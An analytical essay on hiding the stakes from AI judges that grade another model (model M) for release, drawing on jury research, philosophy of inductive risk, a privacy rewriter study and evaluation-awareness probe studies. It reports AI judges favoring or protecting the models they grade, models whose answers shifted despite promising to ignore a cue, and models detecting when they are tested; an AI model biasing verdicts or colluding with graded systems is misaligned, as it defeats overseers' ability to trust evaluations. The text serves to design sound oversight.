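Even when most jurors have no particular expectation, one of them may. If two people in 192 know about the tripling, about 6% of six-person juries will include somebody who does. That juror can tell the others, who will then know about it without having been instructed on what to do with the information. Diamond and Casper found that tripling came up in 3 of the 30 uninformed juries whose transcripts they examined. In one, the foreman, a lawyer, said that he didn't think they were allowed to consider it but that they should. They also repeat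 Judge William Schwarzer's story about a juror in an antitrust trial whose daughter, a law student, had told him that the court would multiply the damages by four.

Diamond and colleagues would decide whether to withhold information from jurors mainly by considering what jurors already believe. Withholding fails if most jurors believe something false, because the court gives up its chance to correct them. It also fails if jurors believe different things, because the outcome then depends on who happens to be on the jury. The court therefore has to find out what jurors expect before it can know whether withholding information will help. Diamond and colleagues complain that hardly anyone had tried to find this out.

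They do think a blindfold is necessary for information that changes how jurors understand the evidence. Jurors who learn that a defendant has a criminal record convict more often, even when the court tells them to use the record only to judge his honesty as a witness. Casper and others found something similar in lawsuits against police officers for illegal searches. What the officers found should be irrelevant, because the legal question is whether they had good grounds before they searched. But jurors who heard that the search had turned up evidence of a crime awarded less, and they remembered the testimony differently. Where a witness had been ambiguous or had said nothing about matters such as the informant's reliability, they filled in details that favored the police. An instruction to ignore the outcome comes too late for jurors who have already used it to interpret the other evidence.

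It isn't obvious which group the consequences of a verdict belong to. A rule about tripling isn't evidence of what the suppliers did, so a juror can assess the loss first and think about the tripling afterwards. That may be why an explanation could work. But the groups aren't clearly separated. The drift in Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of giraffe spots looks more like jurors misremembering testimony than like someone finishing an estimate and then reducing it.

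### Juries that knew about the cutoff

Leibman and colleagues tested whether hiding the cutoff would save defendants money, as the Illinois legislature believed. They filmed a four-hour trial based on a real accident in Indiana. A sixteen-year-old girl pulled out from a side road at a dangerous junction, and a pizza company's truck hit her car and left her with severe brain damage. She sued the company and the state, which was responsible for the road. The jurors were 489 undergraduates, mostly business students. They formed 39 juries that did not know about the cutoff and 45 that knew the girl would get nothing if she was more than 50% at fault.

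Knowing about the cutoff led juries to put more fault on the two defendants together, 44.0% compared with 34.4% for uninformed juries. The whole increase fell on the pizza company, whose share rose from 16.3% to 29.3%, while the state's share fell slightly. Leibman and colleagues point out that the girl's lawyer had spent most of his time attacking the truck driver. The informed juries seem to have found more fault where the lawyer had already argued for it. Among informed jurors, 37.6% agreed that knowing about the cutoff had led them to blame the defendants more.

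But the extra points rarely changed whether she won. She received an award from 12 of the uninformed juries (31%) and 17 of the informed ones (40%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among juries whose findings left her without an award, the informed ones put her fault at 65.9% on average and the uninformed ones at 78.5%. Many of these informed juries seem to have moved toward the cutoff and then stopped, perhaps because the evidence did not justify going further.

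Uninformed juries awarded an average of $973,622 and informed juries $1,029,186, including those that awarded the plaintiff nothing. Leibman and colleagues infer that hiding the cutoff would have little effect on what defendants pay overall, but their experiment was far too small to establish that. Judging by their own test, the true difference could be around $700,000 in either direction. The experiment does support the narrower claim that juries move their findings toward the outcome they want when they know the cutoff.

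The comparison also has a problem, because Leibman and colleagues had the court give the uninformed juries a false belief about the stakes. The court told them to multiply each defendant's share of the fault by the total damages and write down what the girl would receive, as if there were no cutoff. On average they meant her to have $1,414,629, but the cutoff would have taken away nearly a third of that. In 27 of the 39 juries, it would have reduced whatever they awarded to nothing. Jurors in a real blindfolded trial might also guess that there is no cutoff, or they might guess something quite different.

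This flaw makes the experiment more useful for thinking about oversight. Both groups could see that blaming the girl less would get her more money. The informed juries mainly differed in also knowing where the cutoff was (her lawyer also mentioned it in his closing speeches), and that alone apparently moved the defendants' share by almost ten points. This supports withholding the threshold from the judge of model M, even if the judge can guess that a high count is bad for M.

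The effect would probably be much smaller in a case that wasn't close. Leibman and colleagues chose an accident in which reasonable people could put the girl's share of the fault above or below 50%, and they say the cutoff would probably not matter if her fault were slight or overwhelming.

### Special verdicts

A court can try to hide the rule by changing the form of the question. In a general verdict, the jury says who wins and how much they get, so it has to know the law. In a special verdict, the jury gives written answers to specific questions of fact, and the court works out who wins. In a car accident case, the questions might be what percentage of the fault belongs to each driver and how much the injured driver lost in total. The jury can answer both without hearing about any cutoff.

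*Informing the Jury of the Legal Effect of Special Verdict Answers* (1981), a comment in the *Duke Law Journal*, defends both special verdicts and withholding their legal effect from jurors. Separate answers make the jury consider each issue on its own and let trial and appeal courts see how it reached the result. If a jury simply awards $20,000, nobody can tell whether it thought the plaintiff was 20% at fault and had lost $25,000, or was 60% at fault and had lost $50,000. One difficulty with special verdicts is that majorities on the separate questions can add up to an outcome that most jurors would reject.

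The comment cites two cases as evidence that jurors will tailor their answers if they know the rule. In one, a Kansas court told a jury that the plaintiff could recover only if his fault was below 50%, and the jury put it at 49%. That figure looks suspicious, because people rarely arrive at 49% unless they know why it matters. When Diamond and colleagues asked their 192 voters to apportion the blame for an accident, 88% of the answers were multiples of ten and nearly all the rest were multiples of five.

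In the other case, from Minnesota, a jury put the plaintiff's fault at 35% and the damages at $75,000. The court suspected that the jury wanted the plaintiff to have the full $75,000, so it explained that it would deduct 35% and sent the jurors back. They returned with the same percentages and damages of $116,000, which leaves $75,400 after the deduction. The comment treats this as jurors shaping their answers to get the result they wanted. The numbers fit equally well if the jurors had already taken off the 35% the first time, not realising that the court would do it too. The comment describes this mistake elsewhere and calls it a "double deduction". If so, $116,000 was their honest estimate all along, and their first answer was wrong because they didn't know how the court would use it.

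Uninformed juries in Wisconsin made a more predictable mistake. The state originally denied any recovery to a plaintiff who was at least 50% to blame. Juries that didn't know this often split the blame equally, because it seemed fair or because they saw no way to be more precise. They weren't biased, but they didn't know that the difference between 49% and 50% mattered. The legislature eventually let a plaintiff who was exactly half to blame recover, but it still kept the effect of the verdict from juries.

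Special verdicts also hide less than they appear to. Leibman and colleagues describe how courts had to make exceptions to the ban on telling jurors the effect of their answers, because jurors often worked it out. Some effects were common knowledge. Others could be inferred from the order of the questions, since an instruction to answer question 4 only if the answer to question 3 is "yes" reveals a good deal about the effect of question 3. If the question is whether the driver was negligent, writing "yes" on a form differs little from announcing that the plaintiff wins. A special verdict can hide an unusual rule, such as the tripling of damages or a cutoff at an odd percentage of fault, but it does little to hide a consequence that any sensible adult would expect.

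### Whether to tell them

The case for telling jurors seems strongest where they are likely to have a false belief that matters, as with parole. It is weaker where hardly anyone has a view, as with tripling. Telling jurors about tripling and explaining the reason for it worked about as well as silence, and Diamond and Casper prefer telling them mainly because it protects against the occasional juror who has heard something. That is a reasonable argument, but 6% of juries is a small share, and the explanation has to work on all the others.

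Jurors also have to understand the instruction. When Diamond and colleagues gave 21 college students a standard instruction on tripling, only 10 could say afterwards that the plaintiff would receive three times the jury's figure. After the researchers rewrote the instruction in plainer words, the students answered correctly. If a court that had said nothing about tripling began using the standard instruction, half the jury might come away with a new misunderstanding.

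Explaining a rule to jurors works only if they are willing to accept the reason for it. Jurors had no strong objection to the tripling rule. In the survey, 60% thought it was a good idea before hearing its purpose, and 75% of a second group thought so after hearing it. The cutoff is harder to justify to them, since it means a brain-damaged teenager gets nothing because she was 51% to blame instead of 50%. Leibman and colleagues did not test an explanation, and jurors could easily hear one and still find her 50% at fault so that she would receive something.

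Some lawyers would not object to jurors considering the effect of their verdict. On one view, a jury is supposed to apply the community's conscience to the law, and hiding the consequences prevents it from doing so. Deciding who was more to blame for an accident is also partly a moral judgment, and people may reasonably want to know what effect that judgment will have before they make it.

### What carries over to AI judges

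That last argument has no obvious counterpart for an AI judge. Nobody has asked the judge to represent the community, and an overseer who wants its opinion on whether M should be released can ask for that separately. The other arguments mostly apply to an AI judge too.

The risk of a wrong guess is probably greater with AI. Very few jurors have read the antitrust statutes, but a judge model's training data may well have included the developer's release standard, which makes the model like the juror who has heard something about the law. That information may be out of date. Someone who learned the Illinois rule in 1987 would have been wrong about it in 1996, and a model trained before a developer revised its release standard could be wrong about M in the same way. Copies of a model will also tend to share mistakes, so twelve copies may all assume the same wrong limit, whereas twelve jurors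 with different assumptions may correct one another.

The jury research also suggests that asking people whether they knew about a rule can overstate how many did. Diamond and colleagues asked voters how much a plaintiff would receive after a jury found a given loss, and only 1% tripled it. Later in the same survey, they described the tripling rule and asked the same voters whether they had known about it, and 8% said yes. An overseer who asks a judge model to guess the stakes should therefore leave the question open, rather than ask whether it realised that M's release depends on the count.

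In the jury transcripts, jurors who stopped mentioning the tripling may well have kept lowering their awards to offset it. Similarly, the Donation Bet affected the Claude models' answers despite promises in their output to ignore it.

Explaining the decision rule is the most promising idea to borrow, and none of the experiments on AI judges described so far tried it. For M, the equivalent of the court's speech about Congress would be a reminder that the threshold already allows for the danger of a mistaken release. A judge that is merely overcautious might accept that. It wouldn't help with a judge that had its own reasons for wanting M released or held back, unlike the jurors in the antitrust trial, who had never met the road builder and didn't much care who won. If a judge wanted to protect M, as some models protected the agents they graded, explaining the rule would only show it how far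 it had to move the count.

Unlike any court so far, an overseer can also test an explanation on replies whose correct labels are already known, and see whether the judges that receive it count more accurately than those that are told nothing. Diamond and Casper never knew the true loss from the price-fixing. They took it to be between $210,000 and $215,000 because the uninformed and the fully informed jurors both arrived at figures near that range, but both groups could have been wrong.

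## Rewriting the question in neutral terms

Rewording the question takes fewer resources than any other way of hiding the stakes, because it needs no extra judges or verdicts. How much it can hide depends on how many cues can be removed before the question becomes a different one.

### Five changes to one question

The running example started as "Is model M safe enough on pathogen questions to be released?" The table shows how the wording changes as the overseer removes one cue after another.

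| Change | New wording | Cue removed | Cues left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the release | Is M safe enough on pathogen questions? | The action | "Safe enough", the yes-or-no form, M's name, pathogens |
| Drop "safe enough" | Does M give harmful help on at most 2% of these 400 requests? | The request for approval | The limit, "harmful", M's name, pathogens |
| Ask for a rate | On what share of these 400 requests does M give harmful help? | The limit | "Harmful", M's name, pathogens |
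| Rename the model | On what share of these 400 requests does System K give harmful help? | M's name | "Harmful", M's style, pathogens |
| Move to a neutral setting | What share of these 400 replies gives correct instructions for making the food in the request? | "Harmful", pathogens | Perhaps M's style |

A model can only be safe enough for a particular use, and after the first change the judge isn't told which use the overseer has in mind. M might be safe enough for a locked laboratory network but not for public release. The judge has to assume a use, probably public release, in which case the rewording has hidden very little. If it assumes something else, it answers a question the overseer didn't mean to ask.

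Dropping "safe enough" changes the meaning more openly. The judge used to decide what failure rate was acceptable. The overseer has now set the limit at 2%, so the judge only has to find out whether M stays within it. This is the division of work the overseer wanted, but the judge can still see the limit.

Asking for a rate removes the 2% limit from the question without losing the overseer any information. The overseer can compare the rate with the limit and also see whether M failed on one request or on eight, which a "yes" doesn't reveal. The overseer can also replace "harmful", which suggests a safety test, with a description of what to count, such as correct instructions for a step of the procedure named in the request. That keeps the meaning only if the description matches what the overseer considers harmful. This example would exclude the swapped requests that SecureBio found, which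 the overseer might well want to count.

Replacing M's name doesn't change the question's meaning, since the rate depends only on the replies. The replacement is useful because coding agents favored answers that carried certain models' names, even when their grades had no consequences. A name like "Candidate 7" would bring back the cue, so the overseer should choose a neutral one. Models sometimes mention their own names, so the overseer also has to search the replies for M's name. The overseer needs a private record of which configuration of M produced the replies. A judge that knows M's style could still recognize it after these changes.

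The last change alters what the judge is asked to decide. The overseer could turn a request for growing a dangerous bacterium into a request for making yogurt, and edit M's reply to match. The judge would then see no sign of a safety test. But whether M's instructions would have worked depends on the bacterium, and the edited reply could be right for yogurt where the original was wrong, or the other way round. The judge could still tell whether M refused, so this change might suit a count of refusals. It doesn't suit a count of harmful help, because the judge would give a confident verdict on the yogurt instructions instead of the original ones.

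So the overseer can usually rename the model and describe what to count, but not much more. Even that helps only if the overseer rewrites every question the judge sees. If the overseer put only the release questions into one careful template, a judge that knew the overseer's habits could identify every release question from its neutral wording, which would be a more reliable cue than "safe enough".

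### How sure is sure enough

The trouble with "safe enough" is older than AI. Philosophers of science argued about it in the 1950s, when the question was whether scientists can do their work without making moral judgments. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't ("qua" means "in the role of"). His argument has four premises:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
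2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, in moral terms, a mistake would be.

It follows that scientists make moral judgments as part of their work, however impartial they try to be.

Rudner's examples are a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We would demand far more certainty about the drug. We can quantify this with the limit *b*/(*a* + *b*) from the rule for releasing M, where *a* is now the loss from a wrong acceptance and *b* the loss from a wrong rejection. Suppose that tests leave a 5% chance that the drug is poisonous and a 5% chance that the buckles are bad. If selling a bad batch of buckles costs about as much as scrapping a good one, the limit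 is about 50% and the buckles pass easily. If selling the poisoned drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a good batch, the limit is 0.1%, and the drug fails on equally strong evidence.

Statisticians face the same choice when they set a significance level, which fixes how often they are willing to mistake chance for a real effect. According to a textbook Rudner quotes, the usual levels, such as 5% and 1%, have no rigorous theoretical justification. Rudner argues that any good account of what it is to accept a hypothesis has to include weighing the harm of a mistake, though he doesn't claim that scientists always do this consciously. He would have liked to know how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

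Wavell objects in the journal *Zygon* that Rudner's argument covers only hypotheses accepted for medical or social purposes, not those that scientists accept purely to advance knowledge. *Epistemic Virtues*, a more recent defense of another theory of scientific reasoning, also denies that Rudner established the claim in his title. These objections may exempt pure science from Rudner's conclusion, but they don't exempt an overseer's verdict on whether to release M, which is as practical as a verdict on a drug.

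### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, granted that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses. In his view, their job is to say how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do.

His main example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify what the vaccine is for. It is presumably for children, but it could be for pet monkeys, and the evidence might be good enough for monkeys but not for children. A scientist who simply accepted the hypothesis would need a single standard of proof for both uses, and no such standard exists. The problem is worse for a scientific law, because people may rely on it for any number of purposes, and a mistake would be more serious for some than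 for others.

A probability avoids this because it can inform any decision. Jeffrey imagines a skater who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon's skating has a value of 1 and a soaking has a value of −1, the skater weighs 4 × 1 against 1 × 1 and should try the ice. If a soaking in midwinter has a value of −5, the skater's opinion of the ice is the same, but the comparison is now 4 against 5 and the skater should stay on the shore.

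Jeffrey's vaccine example has the same defect as the question "Is M safe enough on pathogen questions?", which refers to a standard but omits the use that would determine it. The overseer adopted Jeffrey's remedy by asking for a rate, although Jeffrey did not offer it as a fully satisfactory account of science.

Rudner considered the proposal three years before Jeffrey's paper. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is *p* accepts the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. The evidence for that hypothesis is never complete either, so the scientist again has to make a value judgment about whether it is strong enough. Henschen notes in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* that the reasoning appears to hold equally well if "probability" is replaced with "degree of confirmation" or "degree of belief".

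Jeffrey could reply that having an opinion is different from accepting a claim about one's opinion. The skater who is 80% confident in the ice only has to act, and can do so without first establishing that the figure is 80%. But a judge has to write a number down, and how long it should keep checking first depends partly on how bad an error would be. So Rudner seems to be right that the value judgment never quite disappears. But the remaining choice is how carefully to measure, and the overseer can make it in advance, for instance by instructing the judge to read every reply twice.

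The form of the answer matters too. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument fails as he gave it, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by generalizing his assumption about the form in which they must report their results. If M's failure rate falls on the border between "low" and "moderate", a judge limited to those words has to pick one, and it will naturally consider which mistake would be worse. It would have much less to decide if it could report 1.9%, with a range.

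### Choices that never reach the overseer

Half a century after Rudner, Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* defended a role for values against Jeffrey's view that scientists can leave the consequences to others. "Inductive risk" is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas agreed with Hempel that a value judgment is never evidence, since wanting a chemical to be harmless does nothing to show that it is. Values enter indirectly, when a scientist decides how much risk of error to tolerate.

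Douglas gives two reasons why scientists can't leave this to the people who use their results. First, people treat what scientists say as authoritative, so a mistaken statement can do harm even if the scientist only meant to inform. The second reason, which matters more here, is that scientists risk error long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, decide which data are sound and interpret what they see. Decision-makers never hear about most of these choices, so they can't weigh them.

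Her first example is the significance level in experiments that test whether chemicals such as dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Control animals get cancer too, so the researchers have to decide how large a difference counts as an effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both kinds of error. Someone who reads only that a chemical had "no significant effect" can't tell how the researchers balanced the two kinds of error.

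The judge of M makes the same kind of choice with each arguable reply. Suppose five replies plainly fit the description and the judge gives each of ten others a 40% chance of fitting it. If it counts only replies with a chance above 50%, its total is 5 and the overseer, whose limit is eight, releases M. With a cutoff of 30%, the total is 15 and the overseer holds M back. The overseer can't tell from the total which cutoff the judge used. Asking for the chance on each reply would make the choice visible, and the expected total would be 5 + 10 × 0.4 = 9. Even that could mislead if all ten replies depend on one disputed point, such as whether swapped requests count, because the true total would then be 5 or 15. The overseer would do better to settle the point and amend the description.

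Douglas's conclusion is a problem for anyone who wants to blind a judge, because she thinks that scientists ought to consider the predictable consequences of their errors and that those who ignore them are reasoning badly. An overseer who hides the stakes takes over that responsibility from the judge, and has to meet it by setting the cutoff, the number of readings and the treatment of unclear cases beforehand. A judge that doesn't know the stakes will make any choice the overseer fails to foresee.

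The overseer can still use this argument to decide which questions to blind. Blinding "Is it safe enough?" would change the question, because the judge needs to know how bad an error would be and will guess if it isn't told. "How often does it fail?" has the same answer whether the overseer plans to release M, retrain it or do nothing with the figure. The overseer may therefore be able to blind that question, provided it has fixed what counts as a failure and how sure the judge must be before counting one.

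### A rewriter tested on private details

An overseer with thousands of questions would want a program to do the rewriting. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) describes one built to protect the privacy of people who mention an illness or a debt when they ask a chatbot for help. The program rewrites the request on the person's own device, a large remote model answers the rewritten version, and a small local model combines that answer with the original request. No judge or verdict is involved, but the task is similar because the rewriter has to remove whatever the remote model doesn't need. For example, it should keep a peanut allergy in a request for hiking snacks but remove it from a request for a file-renaming script.

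Huang and colleagues assembled 3,167 requests and marked which details each task needed and which were sensitive but unnecessary. They then trained the rewriter with a reward of −1 for any leak. Rewrites without leaks earned a higher reward if they kept more of the necessary details, with a deduction for excessive length.

Their main test checked whether an unnecessary detail could still be recovered from the rewritten text, either from shared words or from similar meaning. It found at least one such detail in 8.0% of rewritten general requests and 4.2% of medical ones. They then had GPT-4o-mini look for four kinds of leak, and it found at least one in 68.4% of rewrites. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's results, with an equivalent for the question about M.

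| Leak | What survives the rewriting | Share of rewrites | Equivalent for M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | The detail itself, nearly word for word | 23.0% | "Release" is still in the question |
| Semantic | The same detail in other words | 2.2% | "Release" has become "go live" |
| Inferential | Something from which common knowledge supplies the detail | 8.0% | Counting correct pathogen instructions suggests a safety test |
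| Combination | Harmless details that identify someone when put together | 39.6% | An unnamed new system, a large test set and a deadline just before a launch event |

The two tests measure different things, so the gap between them exaggerates how badly the rewriter did. A medical question has to include symptoms and test results, which together may identify the patient even in a good rewrite, and GPT-4o-mini could count that as a leak. But it also found direct leaks, which are nearly verbatim copies, in 23.0% of rewrites. A search for matching words should catch those, so most likely nobody had marked the leaked details as unnecessary. An overseer who checks rewritten questions against a list of forbidden words will have the same problem, because the check can only find cues that are on the list.

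The rewriter was not much better on this test than three other systems, which leaked in 70.4%, 76.4% and 86.2% of rewrites. In Huang and colleagues' own figures, direct and semantic leaks add up to 25.2% for their rewriter and to 23.4% and 20.0% for two of the others, which contradicts their claim that their rewriter had the lowest combined rate.

Rewriting also made the remote model less useful when the sensitive details were the evidence. On questions in the style of medical board exams, GPT-4o answered 79.5% correctly when given the original text. With rewriting, accuracy fell to 62.0% or 66.7%, depending on which of the two larger local models assembled the final answer. The local model may have caused some of that loss. Presidio, a standard tool that replaces names, dates and similar details with placeholders, offers a cleaner comparison because it leaves the remote model's answer unchanged.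 Accuracy with Presidio was 64.2%, even though it kept 95.3% of the details marked as necessary. The loss was much smaller on ordinary requests, where the protected answer was at least as good as the unprotected one about 95% of the time with the larger local models.

Pathogen replies are more like the medical questions, because the judge has to examine the part that reveals the stakes. Making the rewriter hide more would remove more of the details the judge needs. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for keeping necessary details, the rewriter kept 29.9% of them in medical questions, down from 71.0%.

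In 6.6% of cases, their rewriter also added a sensitive detail that was not in the original, such as a pet Chihuahua in a question about a child who had suddenly turned pale. An extra condition in the description of what to count would be harder to notice than a dog and could change M's total, so somebody should compare each rewritten question with its original. The overseer could also borrow the method of marking details. Before rewriting, they could list what the judge needs and what it doesn't, then check that the new version keeps the needed details and leaves out the rest.

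### What a paraphrase does to a model's suspicions

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a study of 37 open-weight models, that neutral wording had mixed effects on models' ability to tell evaluation from ordinary deployment. In one experiment, they took 400 questions that test this ability, had a language model choose the best of three neutral paraphrases of each, and tested 36 models on the chosen paraphrases. Accuracy fell significantly for 13 of the models and rose for others.

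Stronger rewrites had erratic effects too. One added only an instruction to answer in a fixed format with written reasoning, and a warning that somebody would assess that reasoning. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct had been calling almost every prompt a test, and after this change it called almost every prompt deployment. Its accuracy rose by 11 points, although most of its answers had flipped. The individual figures for this rewrite may be unreliable, because two of the published tables give conflicting results, even on whether accuracy rose or fell for two Gemma models. Still, a rewording that makes one judge less likely to call a prompt a test may not do the same for another, so an overseer would have to test each judge separately.

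Nayan and colleagues then probed the models' activations and report that a probe could still tell test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, after rewrites that ruined the model's own answers. The probe therefore ranked at least 98 of every 100 pairs of test and deployment prompts correctly, compared with 50 by chance. If that held for neutral rewording in general, an overseer could change a judge's answers about the stakes without removing the information from its activations.

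The result is much narrower than that, because it comes from one model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and from three rewrites that added cues instead of removing them. Two of the rewrites added a statement that the model was "undergoing testing". With the simpler of these, the model classified far more of the deployment prompts as tests, as expected if it treated the statement as true. The probe was also trained on prompts from the same set of questions, so it may have picked up any difference between the two halves of that set. Probes that Nayan and colleagues trained on other prompts scored at most 0.60 to 0.86 on these questions, depending on the model, and at most 0.71 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

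Researchers usually train probes for evaluation awareness on benchmark questions and ordinary chats. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid format, such as four lettered options, so a probe might learn to detect only the format, not whether the model is being tested. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined this in a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by having a language model turn real users' requests into benchmark-style questions. A probe trained in the usual way classified 94.5% of these as evaluation, but none of the conversational test prompts. Rewriting the users' requests in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

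Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, and its error rate on the reformatted requests fell to 7.2%. She concludes that this probe had learned the context itself, but it could instead have learned to recognise where the text came from. All her deployment prompts came from one collection of chats, and her conversational test prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark, which look like ordinary conversation but are shorter than the chats. When Nayan and colleagues asked 32 models to sort the same prompts, the best had an AUROC of 0.622, and two that had done fairly well on ordinary transcripts fell to about 0.5.

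An overseer who uses a probe to check a rewriting should therefore vary the wording and the stakes separately, by giving the probe both release questions and other questions in both the old and the neutral wording. If all the release questions used the old wording and all the other questions used the neutral wording, a probe that detected only the wording would appear to detect the stakes.

### Why a readable signal need not move a verdict

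If a careful probe can still read the stakes from a judge's activations after the overseer has made the wording as neutral as possible, the upper bound on the verdict shift offers little protection. When the total variation distance between two sets of prompts is *d*, no classifier can have an AUROC above 1/2 + *d* − *d*²/2. An AUROC of 0.98 therefore requires *d* to be at least 0.8, which means some judge could shift its verdicts by 80 percentage points because of the difference between the two sets.

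Most judges would shift far less, and some not at all. The person who trains a probe knows the right answers and searches thousands of internal numbers for a combination that predicts them. The model may never use that combination. Across the models that Nayan and colleagues tested, how well a probe could tell test transcripts from real ones did not correlate significantly with how well the model itself could (−0.11). They also pushed models' activations toward "test" or "deployment". Doing this at a single layer barely changed how well three models could tell the two apart. Doing it at three layers at once in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, and a random push of the same size did not reproduce the effect. So the signal can affect what a model does, but it may have to be much stronger than normal.

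A judge that used the signal would still need some arguable replies on which it could push its verdicts in one direction. The signal might also reveal only that somebody is testing System K, not what the count will be used to decide.

Nayan and colleagues advise using probe results only as a diagnostic, after controls on behavior. For a rewritten question, the relevant behavior is the verdict, so the overseer should compare the judge's totals for the same replies under the old and new wordings. If the totals agree, the signal the probe can read is probably harmless for that judge and that kind of reply. The overseer would have to repeat the comparison whenever the judge or the kind of reply changes, since a newer judge might use information that the old one ignored.

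## Splitting the question into neutral subquestions

A judge who answers the whole question sees everything the verdict depends on, even if the wording is neutral. An overseer can instead divide the question into narrower ones, give each to a different judge, and combine the answers by a rule that no judge sees, much as a court does with a special verdict. This can hide more than rewording does. But the errors of several judges add up, and judges may do worse when they see only part of the material.

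### Five questions about each reply

In the running example, the overseer wants to know how many of M's 400 replies give harmful help. The overseer could split "harmful help" into five yes-or-no questions and give each question to a separate judge.

| Subquestion | What the judge receives | What it can still infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the reply attempt the task in the request? | The request and the reply | Somebody is counting refusals, probably for a safety test |
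| Could a reader follow the instructions without asking for more detail? | The reply | Somebody cares how usable instructions about pathogens are |
| Are these steps correct? | A list of the steps | The subject is pathogens, but this could be a check on a textbook |
| Are these two organisms the same? | The organisms named in the request and the reply | Very little |
| Does any of these steps go beyond this textbook? | The steps and the textbook | The subject is pathogens, and new information matters |

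A reply counts toward *k* if all five answers are "yes", and the overseer releases M if *k* is at most eight. The judges don't see this rule, the limit or one another's answers. The overseer needs 2,000 verdicts instead of 400.

As far as the judge that compares two names can tell, it could be checking an index. Even if it suspected that a release was at issue, it couldn't tell that "yes" counts against M, so it couldn't help or harm M on purpose. The judge that looks for refusals has much more information, because it reads the whole exchange and its question is typical of a safety test.

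Someone also has to read the full reply and extract the names and the steps. This extractor can guess as much about the stakes as the original judge could, and can change the verdict by leaving out a step. Splitting the question therefore moves some of the leakage from the judges to the extractor.

### What the subquestions reveal together

Putting all five subquestions to one judge has the same drawback as any long series of questions. If each independently doubles the odds that a release is at issue, the judge's probability that it is rises from 10% to 78%. After four subquestions it is 64%, the same probability an observer reached from the phrase "safe enough", so four harmless-looking subquestions can reveal as much as the phrase they replaced.

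With five separate judges, each reaches only 18%. The overseer gets this benefit only by keeping the judges apart. AI judges should be fresh copies with no shared memory, and the files they receive shouldn't carry a common project name. Human judges who share an office may work out the full question by talking to each other.

The 78% is probably too high for the questions in the table, because most of them reveal the same fact, that the subject is pathogens, and a judge learns less from seeing it again. But subquestions can also reveal more together than their separate effects would suggest. Comparing organisms, checking steps against a textbook and looking for refusals are each ordinary tasks, but a model that has read safety evaluators' published methods might recognise the combination.

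A suspicion of 18% could still affect a verdict, and small shifts add up when a reply counts as harmful only if all five judges say "yes". Suppose each judge would say "yes" to an arguable reply 90% of the time, and all five would say it 59% of the time. If suspicion lowers each judge's figure by one point, to 89%, the reply counts as harmful 56% of the time, a drop of three points. Any one judge can also clear a reply by saying "no".

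### Errors that favor release

If each of the five judges is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The overseer counts a reply as harmful only if all five answer "yes", and so misses about 23% of harmful replies. A reply that lacks just one of the five elements is wrongly counted about 4% of the time, because the judge for that element must err while the other four don't. A flat refusal lacks several elements, so it will almost never be counted.

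Suppose ten of M's replies are harmful, two more than the limit allows, and the rest are flat refusals. Even if none of the judges is biased, the expected count is only 7.7, and the overseer would release M about 70% of the time.

Narrow questions are usually easier than broad ones, which makes up for some of the accuracy lost by splitting the question. To match a single judge that recognises 95% of harmful replies, each of the five subquestions would have to be answered correctly about 99% of the time. That seems achievable for comparing two names but optimistic for checking the steps of a laboratory procedure.

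The overseer could measure the loss on replies with known labels and correct the count. It could also put each subquestion to three judges and take the majority answer, which would take 6,000 verdicts. If the judges err independently, this raises the reliability of each answer from 95% to 99.3%, and all five answers are right 96% of the time. The real gain would be smaller with three copies of one model, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

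### Majorities can contradict each other

Taking majorities also creates a problem. Suppose three judges each consider whether the steps in a reply are usable and whether they are correct.

| | Usable? | Correct? | Both? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each finding passes by two votes to one, so a rule that combines the findings counts the reply as harmful, even though only one judge thinks it is. In *Jury Voting Paradoxes*, Iuliano traces this problem to the Italian legal theorist Roberto Vacca, who described it in 1921. Philosophers now call it the discursive dilemma.

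More findings can make the contradiction more extreme. Iuliano imagines a contract claim with five elements and a jury of six. Each element passes five to one, but only one juror accepts all five, because each of the others rejects a different element. The defendant would be liable under a special verdict but would win a direct vote on liability five to one.

Courts have faced a version of this problem. In a Pennsylvania case, a man sued over a shoulder injury from a fall, and ten of the twelve jurors had to agree to reach a verdict. Ten found that his own negligence had not been a substantial cause, and a different group of ten agreed on damages of $51,300. The state's supreme court let the verdict stand, holding that the same ten jurors didn't have to agree on every question.

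A single judge can run into a related problem. Someone who is 60% sure of each of two independent findings should answer "yes" to both, but is only 36% sure that both are true. With five such findings at 85% each, they are only 44% sure that all are true. Iuliano gives these figures and calls the problem the lottery paradox, after a puzzle about someone who believes that each ticket will lose but knows that one will win. If the findings are not independent, for example because usable steps are usually correct too, the probability that both 60% findings are true could be as high as 60%.

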